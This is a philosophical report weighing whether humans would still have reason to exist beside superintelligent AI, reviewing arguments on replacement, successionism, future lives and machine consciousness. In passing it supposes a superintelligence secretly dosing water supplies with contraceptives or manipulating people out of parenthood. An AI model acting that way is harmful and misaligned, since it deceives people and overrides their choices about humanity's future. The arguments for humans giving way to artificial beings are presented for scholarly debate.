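# Would humans still have a reason to exist alongside superintelligent AI? Moral and self-interested grounds

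## What is being asked, and of whom

The ethics of human extinction, a young branch of philosophy, concerns whether the end of humanity would be good or bad, and whether bringing it about would be right or wrong. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that until the nineteenth century hardly anyone in the West thought humanity could die out. People saw nature as a complete "Great Chain of Being" that could not lose any species, and Christian teaching did not allow for humanity simply vanishing. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have since made extinction easy to imagine. Artificial intelligence makes an unfamiliar kind of extinction possible, in which humanity ends but intelligent machines remain.

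Suppose that a superintelligence exists, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, and that with the machines it controls it can do everything humans do. It runs farms and hospitals, proves theorems, and writes novels that human readers prefer to human ones. Suppose also that engineers can build artificial minds that are conscious, fall in love and get jokes, and whose lives go better than ours, with no dementia or chronic pain and very little cruelty. People then gradually stop having children. Nobody forces them to, and nobody dies early. The last humans grow old in comfort, and the last one dies a little over a century after the final birth. Artificial minds take over the land, energy and materials that humans would have used. In this report, "replacement" refers to this outcome.

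Philosophers have described similar endings. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a childless humanity fading out over 120 years. Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humans should make way for better-off artificial beings, and pictures a "gradual petering out" in which the last people have their artificial progeny for company. Philosophers have not settled whether a machine can be conscious, but Shiller and the case above both assume that it can.

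The case deliberately leaves out killing. If killer drones wiped out humanity, everyone would object to the killing, and it would be hard to tell whether anything else was wrong. Without killing, any remaining objection must concern the absence of humans.

### Four questions

The phrase "a reason to exist" has several meanings. It can mean a use, as when an accountant asks why a firm still has a typing pool. But philosophers use "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of somebody doing or wanting something, and existing is not something anyone does. So the question has to specify who would have the reason, and what it would be a reason to do or want. There are at least four such questions here, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

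Does each living person have reason to go on living? Ana, for example, is seventy in the year of the last birth. She gardens, sees her sister on Sundays and is learning the cello, which she plays badly. The superintelligence plays the cello better than anyone has, but many humans already played better than Ana before it existed, and she still enjoyed her lessons.

Do people have reason to bring about further generations? Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, answers no. He argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if humanity died out through people having no more children. These claims are about starting lives, so a person could accept all of them and still have reason to keep her next medical appointment. Conversely, a man of ninety-six who is ill and ready to die may coherently think he has no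 reason to live another year and still put his savings in trust for great-grandchildren who do not exist yet.

We can also ask whether an impartial judge, an imagined observer with no ties to humans or machines, would have reason to want humans to continue. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses an idea of the good that fits this judge. It is "agent-neutral", reflecting no particular individual's perspective, and every being with moral status contributes to it. A being has moral status when its interests count morally for its own sake. Many philosophers tie that status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though Mogensen notes that others would extend it to beings with preferences and no feelings. If the artificial minds in the case have moral status, the judge has to count them too, and might conclude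 that the land and energy would do more good if they went to the machines. Ana's niece, who badly wants a baby, would still have her own reason to have one even if the judge reached that conclusion.

The last question is whether the superintelligence has reason to keep humans. The answer can differ from the judge's. If the judge decides that humans should continue, a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi may still have no reason to keep them. A superintelligence that its makers successfully designed to look after people would keep them even if the judge were indifferent.

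Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, contrasts a "coexistence view", on which humans live on beside their superior successors, with a "replacement view", on which they do not. Torres calls coexistence implausible because humans would be useless to their successors and would occupy resources the successors could use for something else. This argument would be decisive if the successors kept only what was useful to them. Not every intelligent being does that, since people keep elderly cats, and whether a superintelligence would do so depends on its goals.

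### Kinds of reason and kinds of value

Even people who agree that humans should continue may have quite different reasons for thinking so.

A self-interested reason is one that someone has because the act would make their own life go better. Ana has a self-interested reason to see the dentist about an aching tooth. A partial reason rests on the agent's relation to someone or something, such as kinship, loyalty or shared membership. A father has a partial reason to go to his own daughter's school concert even when there is a better one across town. An impartial moral reason holds for any agent, whatever their ties to those affected. If a stranger collapses at a bus stop, whoever is standing there has an impartial moral reason to call an ambulance.

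The same act can rest on different kinds of reasons, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* shows how to tell them apart. A woman has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. She would have just as much reason to phone a stranger whom it would please equally if what matters is making *someone* happy, but not if what matters is that the person is *her friend*.

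The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this test a formal shape. Write the reason as a rule about any person p and any act A:

- Person p has a reason to do A if A would bring somebody happiness.
- Person p has a reason to do A if A would bring happiness to a friend of p.

Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral when the condition after "if" does not mention p, as in the upper rule, and agent-relative when it does, as in the lower rule. The philosopher Philip Pettit's examples of agent-relative reasons are that an act is in a man's own interest, that it benefits his children, and that he promised to do it. Self-interested and partial reasons are therefore both agent-relative under Nagel's distinction. They still need separate names here, because "it would be good for me if humanity went on" and "they are my kind" are different pleas and could fail for different reasons.

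The test is uncomfortable when applied to humanity. Suppose someone says that there should be people two centuries from now because their lives would be happy. That reason applies equally well to artificial minds that would be just as happy. If she says instead that those people should exist because they would be her descendants, her reason does not extend to artificial minds, or at least not easily. It is disputed whether a tie to a whole species can give as strong a reason as a tie to a daughter.

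We need to divide value in a similar way. Something has instrumental value when it is valuable as a means to something else, as a bus ticket is for getting across town. Something has final value when it is valuable for its own sake, as an evening with old friends is. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes the philosopher Johann Frick's definition of final value as value that is independent of any instrumental value the thing may have for anyone. Frick thinks that humanity has final value.

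Final value is easy to confuse with intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its internal properties alone. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers had wrongly merged the distinction between final and instrumental value with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) sets out a claim that followed from this criticism, that some final values are not intrinsic. A grandmother's wedding ring makes this plausible. Its gold is no different from the gold in a jeweller's shop, but her family treasures the ring for its own sake because she wore it. If such value is real, then showing that artificial minds match or surpass humans in every internal property would not be enough to show that they have everything of value that humans have.

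In the gentle fade-out, the superintelligence has taken over every task, so humans no longer have instrumental value as workers. A defence of their continued existence must rest on instrumental value that does not come from doing the work best, on final value, or on what humans want for themselves and one another.

### Going extinct and being extinct

"Extinction" can mean a process or the condition that follows it. Torres calls these Going Extinct and Being Extinct, and compares them to dying and being dead. A person can dread the pain of dying and have no feelings about being dead, or dread both.

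Torres imagines two people who are asked whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. The first objects only to the horrific suffering and the loss of about eight billion lives cut short, because on this view nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. The second also counts the people who would now never live, a number the astronomer Carl Sagan put at 500 trillion if humanity lasted another ten million years. The two would disagree about the fade-out, in which nobody suffers and no life ends early. The first has little left to object to, while the second may still call the result a disaster. Torres credits the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick with probably being the first to see this implication. Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though he found nothing obviously wrong with celibacy.

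In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replied that Torres's argument needs correcting at several points. One can use the distinction between process and state without accepting any of Torres's later conclusions.

Replacement complicates the position of the person who mourns the unborn. Extinction by pandemic would leave a planet with no people and nobody to take their place, while the fade-out would leave one full of artificial minds with good lives. If the empty planet is bad because it lacks happiness, the full one may not have that problem. A mourner who thinks it is bad specifically because it lacks humans has to explain why humans in particular matter. The judgment also depends heavily on the alternative, since a world of artificial minds without humans may look fine compared with an empty one but poor compared with one in which the two live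 together.

Benatar distinguishes two ways humanity could go extinct, a "killing-extinction" and a "dying-extinction". Torres explains that, roughly, people undergo the first against their will and the second by choice. Benatar thinks humanity's end would be a good thing, but he accepts only a dying-extinction, which people would bring about by having no children. The fade-out is designed to be a dying-extinction. Shiller also rules out coercion and suicide as means, and would not bar anyone from having children.

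Real endings might be harder to classify. If a superintelligence secretly added a contraceptive to the water supply, nobody would die early, but nobody would have chosen the outcome either. Torres considers a version in which it talks everyone out of parenthood. People would have made up their own minds if it used good arguments, but that is much less clear if it used a superhuman talent for manipulation. Consent could also be incomplete. Torres points out that extinction does not require everybody to stop having children, since a birth rate that stays below replacement is enough, and that a species can become too small to recover. Estimates of that minimum for humans range from 150 people to 40,000. A few thousand people who very much wanted the species to go on might therefore be unable to sustain it because of everyone else's free choices. The case as told does not include such people,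 since everyone in it is content to stop.

### Who counts as humanity

Most people use "human extinction" to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, but several of the philosophers who have written most about preventing it define humanity more broadly. Nick Bostrom, who helped establish the study of risks to humanity's survival, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

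These choices have large effects. For a civilisation that never leaves Earth, Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of 10^14 future lives if digital life is impossible and 10^18 if it is possible. For one that spreads across the Milky Way, the figures are 10^36 and 10^45. So if digital life is possible, most of the "human" future they want to protect may consist of digital beings.

The wide definitions also change whether the fade-out counts as human extinction. Torres combines Bostrom's definition with a minimal account of extinction, on which humanity is extinct if it had members at one time and has none later. Taken together, these imply that the fade-out is not human extinction, because the superintelligence is intelligent and comes from Earth. It would not be extinction even if the superintelligence had murdered everyone. Greaves and MacAskill's definition gives the same result as long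 as the artificial minds count as our descendants and have a moral status comparable to ours. Greaves and MacAskill could still call the murder of eight billion people a horrible catastrophe, but in Torres's comparison it would be closer to genocide than to omnicide, the killing of everybody. Two people can therefore both oppose human extinction while one of them is working to build the beings that will supplant *Homo sapiens*.

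Finneron-Burns considers cases in which the species survives but something else seems to have ended. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In a third, every human lives a wretched life. If humanity is over in these cases, it must consist of more than living human bodies. But if it consists only of reason, culture and flourishing, machines with those things could carry it on without any humans. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as requiring human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On that definition, replacing humans with machines would end humanity, however accomplished the machines were.

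Mogensen doubts that anyone can settle the definition before settling what they care about. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will count only future beings fairly similar to present people in body and mind. Someone who cares about which values govern the future may accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for the right reasons. Mogensen adds that the rival meanings are likely to coincide over short periods, since *Homo sapiens* is the only candidate. In the fade-out, however, they diverge within a lifetime or two.

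From here on, "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, because this definition leaves the argument open. If artificial minds already counted as humanity, as the wide definitions allow, there would be no question of whether humanity should give way to them. Finneron-Burns's definition also builds in part of the answer, because it makes what is valuable about humans part of the word's meaning.

It also groups together two camps that disagree. Successionism is the view that AI should take humanity's place, or that this would be acceptable. Torres objects that the label is now used for people who would hand the world to newly built AIs, which hides a rival camp who want existing people to become posthuman by merging with machines or being copied into software. The difference may matter enormously to the individuals involved, since some of them expect to survive the change, but it matters less for the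 species. If every living person chose to upload and no one had children, *Homo sapiens* would end with the death of the last biological body, even if the uploaded people lived on.

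## Reasons that depend on what humans do for the world

Several well-known arguments for humanity's survival start from something valuable that humans do, add that nothing else in the known universe does it, and conclude that humans should continue. A superintelligence could make the second step false by doing the same thing better. The argument would then give no reason to keep humans, even if what they did was still valuable. Lighthouse keepers lost their jobs in a similar way. Ships still needed the light after lamps became automatic, but they no longer needed a keeper to tend it.

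Humans might still have a reason to exist if they could add to the machines' work, as a lighthouse keeper might spot a rowing boat that an automatic lamp would miss. But humans use land and energy, so their contribution would have to be worth more than what machines could do with the same resources. In the gentle fade-out, where machines do everything at least as well, it is hard to think of a contribution that valuable. The arguments are more likely to succeed for jobs that machines perhaps cannot do at all.

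### The only moral agents

A moral agent is a being that can act on judgements about right and wrong. Torres quotes Ord's suggestion that humans may be "the only moral agents that will ever arise in our universe". In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that this gives humanity "massive instrumental value". He believes other animals matter for their own sake, but chimpanzees will never organise the rescue of another species. In roughly a billion years the brightening sun will make Earth too hot for complex life, and only humans could prevent that, perhaps by shading the planet.

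A superintelligence that cared about animals could do this job and put up the sunshade itself. Ord's definition of humanity is wide enough to allow for this. He would accept digital beings as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil our potential, but not successors of little value. His argument therefore gives people a strong reason to survive until such heirs exist and to take great care over what the heirs value, but much less reason to stay on afterwards.

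Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, adopt a more general argument by the philosopher Guy Kahane about humanity's place in the cosmos. Kahane holds that a thing matters within a domain to the extent that it contributes to the domain's total intrinsic value. If the domain is the whole universe, and only life on Earth has intrinsic value, then all the value in the universe depends on life on Earth. If humans are also worth far more than other animals, most of that value depends on humans.

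Suppose the animals are worth 1 unit and the humans 9. Humans then account for 90 per cent of the value in the universe. If artificial minds worth 990 units come along, the human share drops below 1 per cent, even though human lives are worth as much as before.

Kahane's idea also measures only how much depends on us, not whether our existence is good. He points out that even pessimists, who think life on Earth has negative value, can accept his premise. A species that knew only misery could be cosmically significant even though the universe would be better without it.

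Lavazza and Vilaça think that value can be passed on. They would have us build artificial heirs that are at least "sentient (conscious) or rational", but only if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe out humanity. They hope this would save human value "at least partially". Any value the heirs can carry gives no reason to prefer humans to them. But "partially" leaves room for some value that no heir could carry, which would have to be a value humanity has for its own sake.

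Torres reports that the philosopher Hans Jonas thought humans, because they are free, are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for their actions. He called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", so morality would vanish with them. According to an essay in Philosophy World Democracy, Jonas did not think rights or reciprocity could support a duty to people who do not exist yet. He appealed instead to responsibility itself, which in his view obliges anyone who bears it to make sure that others will bear it after them, and he concluded that there should be people in the future.

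Jonas's conclusion is about people, but his premise is only about bearers of responsibility, so it matters whether a machine can be one. A program might allocate a hospital's ventilators more fairly than any committee could, but one night make a mistake that leads to a man's death. It could send his widow an accurate explanation and avoid repeating the mistake. It is much less clear that it could be sorry or deserve her anger, and Jonas's argument seems to require something of that kind. The artificial minds in the fade-out fall in love and get jokes, so they should be capable of remorse too. If they can feel remorse and act on it, morality would still have a place in the world without us.

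One can also doubt that such a duty exists. Owen Clifton, whose article Queen's University summarises, examines the related proposal that extinction is bad because it would end rational activity. He objects that we have reason to help people become rational, but that this gives us no reason to create more people who would be rational. The same objection applies to Jonas. A mother has good reason to raise her son to be responsible, but it does not follow that she had reason to have him in order to add a responsible person to the world.

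### Unfinished projects

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops a remark that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made in 1978. Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them, but he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity had started long endeavours it had not completed. He took this to be a personal preference. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, treated unfinished business as an obligation, alongside fairness to future generations and keeping their options open. Tonn used these three obligations to calculate that the acceptable risk of extinction is at most 10^-20, or one chance in a hundred billion billion.

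In Knutzen's version, only projects with a goal count. The goal of science is the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Art has no such goal, so it makes sense to ask whether people should continue it but not whether they should complete it. The goal must also be worth reaching, since nobody has reason to finish a worthless project merely because it is under way. Knutzen accepts the awkward consequence that this reason to avoid extinction would lapse if humanity completed all its worthwhile projects.

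A superintelligence might bring that day forward by finishing physics itself. If the point was for somebody to understand nature, humans could then stop, but if the point was for humans to do it, the machine may have spoiled the project. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they do not live to see. Most spectators would not credit the team with a win if its last runner handed the baton to an outsider on a motorcycle. A superintelligence has a better claim to be on the team, though, because humans built it and it would start from their discoveries.

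Knutzen gives little support to the idea that achievements count only if humans complete them. Knutzen does describe future human beings as carrying the baton, but also thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care chiefly about our own contribution, and says we can find such achievements important in themselves. People who agree will find it hard to insist that their species' contribution is what matters most.

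Understanding is harder to delegate to AI than discovery, because nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf. If the goal is for humans to comprehend nature, they would still have a great deal to learn from what AI discovered, and each generation would have to learn it anew. Clifton's objection also applies here, though. Understanding physics is good for the people who exist, but that may not be a reason to create more people who would need to learn it.

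Other projects seem to require humans by definition. Torres cites a 1971 article by I. F. Clarke that lists world peace and universal prosperity among humanity's unfinished business. A superintelligence could help negotiate peace, but only humans can be at peace with one another. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, include an obligation to protect "the essential nature of what it means to be human", which nobody could meet by replacing humans with machines. Knutzen has a good reply to the examples about peace and justice. We have reason to make sure that people live in peace *if* there are people, but that doesn't give us a reason to make sure there are people, just as a headteacher's duty to stop bullying in her school is not a reason to keep the school open.

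Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that Knutzen's reasons need not run out. Masny draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. If the same is true of humanity as a whole, art and mutual care can give it meaning, as science can. Builders can finish the Sagrada Família in Barcelona after more than 140 years, but art has no end point, and laws against slavery need constant upkeep. Even a humanity that had never started a worthwhile project would have reason to survive, because it might start one.

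Masny's version gives humans a stronger reason to exist than Knutzen's does, because a machine cannot deliver engagement as a product. Masny imagines two futures in which humanity completes science, one in fifty years and one in five thousand, and thinks they are equally meaningful if billions of people take an equivalent part in each. A superintelligence that completed science in an afternoon would supply the result without that participation. Yet the artificial minds in the fade-out could be engaged too, if they care about what they are doing. A world full of artificial painters and physicists would not lack meaning on Wolf's account, so Masny's argument favours keeping engaged beings of some kind, whether human or artificial.

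### The number of future lives

Longtermists, who hold that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, often argue against human extinction by pointing to the number of people who could live in the future. The argument usually rests on the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total. If future lives would be good on balance, extinction would make the outcome worse by preventing them.

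In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) reached his figure of 500 trillion future people by assuming that the population stays the same size, people live for about 100 years, and humanity lasts ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes, each with about five billion people. The result is quite sensitive to the last assumption. Ord estimates that a typical species lasts about one million years, which would cut Sagan's total to 50 trillion, although Ord also mentions that horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years. The *Supplementary Materials* to *What We Owe the Future* cite an estimate of at least 100 trillion lives for a humanity that stays on Earth.

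The figure of 10^58 requires much more. It comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that circulates online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. In this scenario, a technologically mature civilisation sends out self-copying probes at 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light. Pablo (2022) puts the number of stars within reach at 10^18 to 10^20. The civilisation then surrounds stars with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture a star's energy, to power computers. According to a reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, this would allow at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 simulated human lives, or 10^27 operations per life. The argument also works only if these simulated people are conscious and glad to be alive, because a computation that nobody experiences adds no well-being.

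Pablo's figure for biological humans spread across the same stars is only about 10^35, or one for every 10^23 digital people in the larger estimate. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, calculates an expected number of about 10^30 people, most of them digital too, after allowing for the chance that none of this expansion happens. Even on very pessimistic assumptions about the chances of expansion, Newberry's total is still around 10^28.

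These estimates, like Greaves and MacAskill's, are so large because they count digital people, and humans matter to such a future mainly because somebody has to start it. That job is extremely important while nobody else can do it, but a superintelligence able to build the probes and run the minds would take it over. Sagan counted biological people, but on the total view his number gives no stronger reason to keep humans, because equally happy machines would do just as well. He also mentioned the loss of culture and science, and the significance of our ancestors' lives. Ord has always found the argument from huge numbers "a bit like a trick", though he cannot identify the step that goes wrong.

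### Jobs that need somebody to do them

The lighthouse example works because ships need only the light. The value of some other activities depends on their being done by a subject, a being with a point of view and experiences of its own. Appreciating music is one of these, because it takes more than the right behaviour. A machine could write flawless programme notes for a Schubert quartet, but if nothing in the machine hears the music, it has not appreciated the concert. Moral responsibility may also need a subject, if it includes being able to feel remorse.

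Knutzen imagines thousands of people holding up lights to form a beautiful pattern visible only from space. Nobody is ever in space to see it, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless, and considers the objection that scientific progress may be pointless in the same way when it makes no one better off. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, is something people take part in and care about. That reply would not apply to unconscious machines. If they completed physics after the last human died, the theory would be like the lights, because nobody would see it and nobody would have cared about making it.

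The rule about better workers has an exception for jobs that need a conscious subject, but that subject does not have to be human. If artificial minds are conscious, as they are in the fade-out scenario, they can listen to Schubert, regret their mistakes and be curious about physics. The exception therefore protects humans only if the machines are not conscious, or if nobody can tell whether they are.

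### Humans as insurance

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) treats general intelligence and consciousness as distinct, so a system might have one without the other. If that is right, even a superintelligence's most impressive achievements would not prove that it feels anything. According to an old argument, people know that they themselves are conscious, and assume that others are because others have similar brains and bodies and wince at the same things. A machine may share only the behaviour, and if it was trained on human writing, it would have learned to write movingly about grief whether or not it had ever felt any.

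Whether a machine could be conscious is unsettled, because theories of consciousness conflict on which differences between machines and us matter. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Others think that consciousness depends on being alive, and in particular on a body's constant work of keeping itself going. If they are right, a computer could reproduce everything a person says and does and still feel nothing. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer might have almost no experience.

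If humanity fades out on the assumption that its successors are conscious, and that assumption is false, the machines would continue to write novels without experiencing anything. It is also doubtful that anything would notice the mistake with no humans left. Keeping some humans would guard against this. It would also keep the decision open, since humanity could still choose to fade out later, but extinction would be hard to reverse.

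The strength of this argument depends partly on one's attitude to risk. For example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the machines are conscious, and that with all the available resources they would produce 1,000 units of value if conscious and none if not. If we reserve 1 per cent of the resources for humans, the humans produce 1 unit for certain, and the machines produce 990 if they are conscious.

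- With no humans, the expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900.
- With humans, it is 0.9 × 990 + 1 = 892.

Keeping humans lowers the total by 8 units on average. In general, let V be the value that conscious machines would produce with all the resources, H the value that humans would produce with them, and p the probability that the machines are conscious. Giving humans a share s then changes the expected total by s(H − pV). The expected total rises only if p is below H/V, which is 10 per cent in the example. The better machines are at turning resources into well-being, the lower that threshold is. Somebody who wants the highest expected total could therefore be quite unsure whether machines are conscious and still choose not to keep humans.

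But a homeowner buys insurance even though she expects to pay more in premiums than she gets back, because losing the house would ruin her. In the example, giving up 8 units removes a 10 per cent chance that nothing of value is left, and many people would think that well worth it. The actual sacrifice could be far smaller. If the machines can reach 10^18 stars, leaving humans the sun would mean giving up a billionth of a billionth of what they have.

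Most obviously, evidence that machines are conscious would weaken the argument. A superintelligence might develop a theory that made surprising predictions about human experience, such as which patients are aware under anaesthetic, and doctors could check these against what the patients later reported. If the theory kept passing such tests, it would deserve some trust when applied to machines, though perhaps not complete trust, since every test would have been on humans. As confidence in machine consciousness grew, there would be less reason to keep humans as insurance, because their role was to preserve consciousness until others could be trusted to do so.

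Dogs and elephants also have a good claim to feelings, so if the aim is simply to avoid a universe without experience, a large nature reserve would be enough. The case for keeping humans as insurance needs the further premise, which many people accept, that human lives contain something elephants' lives do not, such as science or moral responsibility. Even then, the argument supports keeping a secure population, not necessarily billions of people. Frozen embryos would not be enough, because the machines would have to decide when to thaw them, and the insurance is meant for the case where the machines lack the feelings they appear to have.

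The policy has no value for anyone who agrees with Benatar that coming into existence is always a serious harm. Doubt about machine consciousness also raises the worry that the machines might be conscious and miserable. Klotz argues that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for making sure it can flourish, and urges caution about creating conscious ones at all. Keeping humans would not help machines that suffer, but the risk of such suffering is a reason to delay building the successors, which would leave humans in place for now.

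Klotz's main argument could be a reason to keep humans as insurance against a different danger, that their AI successors will not last. The most durable lineages on Earth, such as horseshoe crabs, have no general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. Klotz thinks that even an artificial general intelligence with the right goals would inherit this tendency. If so, it would be unwise to leave everything to the machines. But the evidence is thin, because it includes only one generally intelligent species, which has not died out. Humans would also be a poor backup if they shared the machines' weakness, especially if they lived on the same planet when something went wrong.

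## The argument that humans should make way for better-off artificial beings

If machines did every job better, humans would lose one kind of reason to continue, but that alone would not give them a reason to stop. Shiller thinks they would have one. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with better lives, and Shiller finds "something selfish" in our fear of such beings. The argument runs as follows:

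1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble human minds in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without the failings that make human lives worse than they could be.
3. We should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those generations are (the Future Nonmaleficence Principle).
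4. If so, we should also greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, again even if our choice affects who they are (the Future Beneficence Principle).
5. Resources are finite, and artificial beings would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
6. Humanity could come to an end at little cost to the people alive at the time.
7. Therefore we should bring about our own extinction and devote the resources to artificial beings.

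Shiller assumes the first two steps and defends them only briefly. If electronic parts can do what neurons do, a creature with the right arrangement of them should act as we do, and we would feel strong pressure to believe that it also had experiences like ours. Humans have failings because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. These failings include knees that wear out, desires that nothing could satisfy and a readiness to dislike strangers, and an engineer could leave them out of an artificial being.

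Besides ruling out force, Shiller leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to carry on, and says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. The reasoning also extends beyond humans. Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings too, which would also end suffering in the wild. By the same reasoning, the first artificial beings would have reason to make way as soon as somebody could design happier or cheaper ones.

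### From not harming to helping

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Suppose a government burns its coal for cheap electricity now, causing floods and failed harvests two centuries later. The policy also changes which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive, so by then none of the people alive would have existed if the coal had stayed in the ground. A farmer on the flooded coast cannot complain that the government made her worse off, because without the policy she would never have been born, and her life, though hard, is worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Nearly everyone still thinks the policy is wrong, so a principle against harming future generations has to cover choices that leave no particular person worse off.

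Once it does, Shiller argues, it is hard to justify leaving out benefits. One possible reason to treat harms and benefits differently is that harming is doing something, while failing to help is only letting something happen, as pushing a child into a pond is worse than walking past a child who is drowning. Shiller distrusts that distinction and suspects that much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it, which is irrelevant here because neither principle mentions intentions. Another possible reason is that lowering people's well-being is wrong but raising it is optional. This doesn't separate the two cases, because burning the coal lowered nobody's well-being. It led to a worse-off population instead of a better-off one, and filling the world with humans when happier beings were possible would do the same. A third is that burning coal pushes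 history off a better course, whereas having human children leaves it where it was heading. Shiller doubts that history has a settled course when so much depends on what we choose.

Another argument for counting benefits to future people is that almost any large policy has both good and bad effects on people in the far future. A railway may bring a century of trade and family visits, but it may also kill someone at a level crossing in 2140. If harms to future people counted and benefits did not, nobody could justify building the railway.

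That seems right, but it isn't enough for Shiller's replacement argument, because benefits might make up for harms without being reasons to create someone. A father can think that the pleasures of his daughter's life more than make up for her toothaches without thinking that those pleasures were a reason to have her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan draws this distinction between goods that give us reasons and goods that only cancel out bads.

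Shiller also supports the argument with Julian Savulescu's principle that people who can select among possible children should choose the one with the best expected life. Savulescu had the screening of human embryos in mind, but the principle seems to favour an artificial child if that child would have a better life than any human one. Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, draws the same implication but rejects the principle because parents' own interests and happiness matter too. Balistreri prefers to hold parents responsible for giving a child a good life, which need not be the best one available, and a great many human lives would meet that standard.

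Under Balistreri's alternative, however, the case for having human children could depend on how well a machine-run society treated them. Balistreri fears that if machines held every important role, humans might no longer have good enough lives, and responsible parents would then have reason to prefer artificial children. One can doubt this, since most people have never held an important role and many of them have had good lives.

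### Imperfect lives and improved humans

One objection is that human lives are good partly because of their imperfections. If every wish came true at once, life might be pleasant but rather empty. Shiller grants that obstacles make lives better, and that an obstacle may be worth overcoming only if one could fail. But evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some difficulties do improve a life, engineers could include them. Shiller imagines, for example, artificial beings who look for love and mostly fail to find it because of their neurotic insecurities.

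A critic might answer that overcoming obstacles is worth less when somebody has put them there on purpose, as in a treasure hunt in one's own garden. This may be true of obstacles we set for ourselves. But an artificial being would not have chosen its insecurities any more than we chose ours, so it is hard to see why overcoming them would be a lesser achievement.

We could also improve humans instead of replacing them. Medicine might cure ageing, and genetic changes might make us kinder. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that wasn't designed for repair, particularly because our characters depend on a complex mix of genes and upbringing that is hard to alter without causing other problems. When Shiller wrote this in 2017, AI was advancing faster than psychology, but here we are assuming that a superintelligence already exists. A superintelligence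 that can design a contented mind from nothing might well be able to cure arthritis and depression too.

Shiller's second reply does not depend on who wins this race. Even perfect humans would have bodies of a certain size, which need food and therefore farmland. Artificial beings that did not need organic matter could make the same resources go much further. So the argument can work even if humans are perfectly happy and their lives are no worse than artificial ones, as long as they use more resources.

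### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Utilitarians hold that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, which means giving resources to whoever benefits most from them. Among humans this usually favours sharing, because a second winter coat does less for a person than the first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from resources than anyone else, however much it already has. Suppose one guest at a dinner gets a thousand times as much pleasure from every mouthful as anyone else and never gets full. A utilitarian host should give him everybody's dinner. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and for a long time its defenders could answer that no such being existed.

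Digital minds might change that. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), use the kinder name "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are better than any human at turning resources into well-being. There are several ways in which a digital mind could manage this:

- It could be cheap to run. A human brain needs about 20 watts, but the average person uses more than 2,000 watts in all, including farming, heating and transport. If an artificial mind needed only as much power as a brain, the energy that supports one human would support a hundred of them.
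- It could run fast. At a hundred times human speed, it would live through a century of experience in a year. This saves time more than electricity, because a faster program also does more computing each second.
- It could have better moods. Designers might make contentment its normal state, keep pain brief, or give it joys that are more intense than any human brain can produce.
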